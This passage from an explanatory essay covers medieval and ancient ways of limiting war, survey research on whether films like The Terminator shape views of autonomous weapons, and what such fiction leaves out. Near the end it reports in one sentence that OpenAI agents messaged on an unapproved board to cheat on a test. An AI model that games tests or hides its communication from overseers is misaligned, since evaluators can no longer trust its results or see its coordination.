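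The exaggeration had some truth in it. Captains had reason to avoid battles with heavy losses, because trained soldiers and horses were their capital, prisoners could be ransomed, and an enemy could become their employer the next year. An AI system that was trying to capture its rival's drones or chips would have a similar reason for restraint. But the captains' restraint depended on both sides having the same incentives. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, his army massacred people in the captured town of Mordano, and Italian cities couldn't rely on their customs to protect them.

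### Combat by champions

Ancient writers describe a more direct way to avoid a battle, in which each army chooses one or a few champions and agrees to accept the result:

| Contest | What was at stake | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and Menelaus, in the *Iliad* | Helen and her treasure | A goddess rescued Paris, an ally of Troy broke the truce, and the war went on |
| David and Goliath, in the Bible | The loser's people would serve the winner's | The Philistines fled, and the Israelites chased and killed them |
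| 300 Spartans and 300 Argives, about 546 BC, in Herodotus | The district of Thyrea | Both sides claimed victory, so their armies fought a full battle |
| The Horatii and the Curiatii, in Livy | Whether Rome or Alba Longa would rule the other | Alba submitted, then betrayed Rome in its next war |

These stories are partly or wholly legendary, and writers may have preferred to record the contests that went wrong, but the failures are easy to understand. At Thyrea, two Argives and one Spartan survived until nightfall, and both sides claimed victory. The Argives went home to announce that they had won, since more of their men had survived, while the Spartan stayed on the field and took equipment from the dead. A contest between drones would need clear rules about what counts as winning, and a judge that neither side could hack.

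When two people fought to settle a lawsuit in a medieval trial by combat, a court with power over both of them enforced the result. Companies whose AI systems had a dispute could also go to court, and would have little need for the systems to fight. AI systems outside any court's control could give the disputed chips to a third party before the contest, but that party would have to be strong enough to resist the loser and honest enough not to keep the chips.

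### Does fiction shape what people think?

Officials and campaigners have often used *The Terminator* to discuss real weapons. According to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to the Terminators" and the machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, tells people to picture the film's humanoid robot and then "throw that away". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him wondering whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron hadn't made the films.

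Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of such films in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018). They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinions. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

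The two report in Good Authority that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" didn't increase opposition.

This is good evidence that a brief reminder or a frightening name doesn't change most people's minds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves, because the researchers couldn't choose who had watched them. People who already worry about technology may watch more science fiction, and someone who has never seen *The Terminator* may still have absorbed its ideas from jokes and news reports.

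In a later study, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. In India, 57 per cent said popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate military AI, as did 51 per cent in the United States, while 51 per cent in Japan were unsure. Stories about smarter weapons that can both attack and protect people were the most influential across the four countries, ahead of stories about AI overthrowing its creators. However, people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and Bode and colleagues don't claim that the stories caused these opinions.

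For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. They mostly used it as shorthand rather than as a prediction, although they thought milder versions of such problems could be real. They found it much harder to describe a good future in detail. Films may therefore affect which futures people can imagine more than which ones they expect.

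### What the stories leave out

These stories mostly ignore the work of keeping machines running. Skynet's robots don't wait for spare parts, and the claws don't need anyone to recharge them. The machines also tend to be either fully autonomous or fully under someone's control, whereas some of the drones over Ukraine divide the work between a pilot and software.

Science fiction tends to drop governments and companies from the plot once the machines take over. Bode and colleagues cite research arguing that films about superintelligent machines hide the people and business interests behind real AI. Reynolds (2023) contrasts popular stories with "mundane" military uses such as processing data and advising commanders. Armies already use AI in these ways to help decide whom to attack.

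The stories anticipated some real problems. Dick's wrist tabs are an early version of the identification codes that a robot would use to recognize which machines and people to spare, and his disguised robots show how an enemy could exploit gaps in such a system. Colossus and Guardian, which set out to rule the world, communicate in ways their builders can't follow, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved, though they were only trying to cheat on a test.

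Most of these works are about machines threatening people, and only *Person of Interest* makes a war between AI systems its main subject. Writers need human characters in danger and fights that an audience can see. A war that two AI systems finished in seconds inside a network would make a poor film, so its rarity in fiction isn't evidence that it is unlikely.
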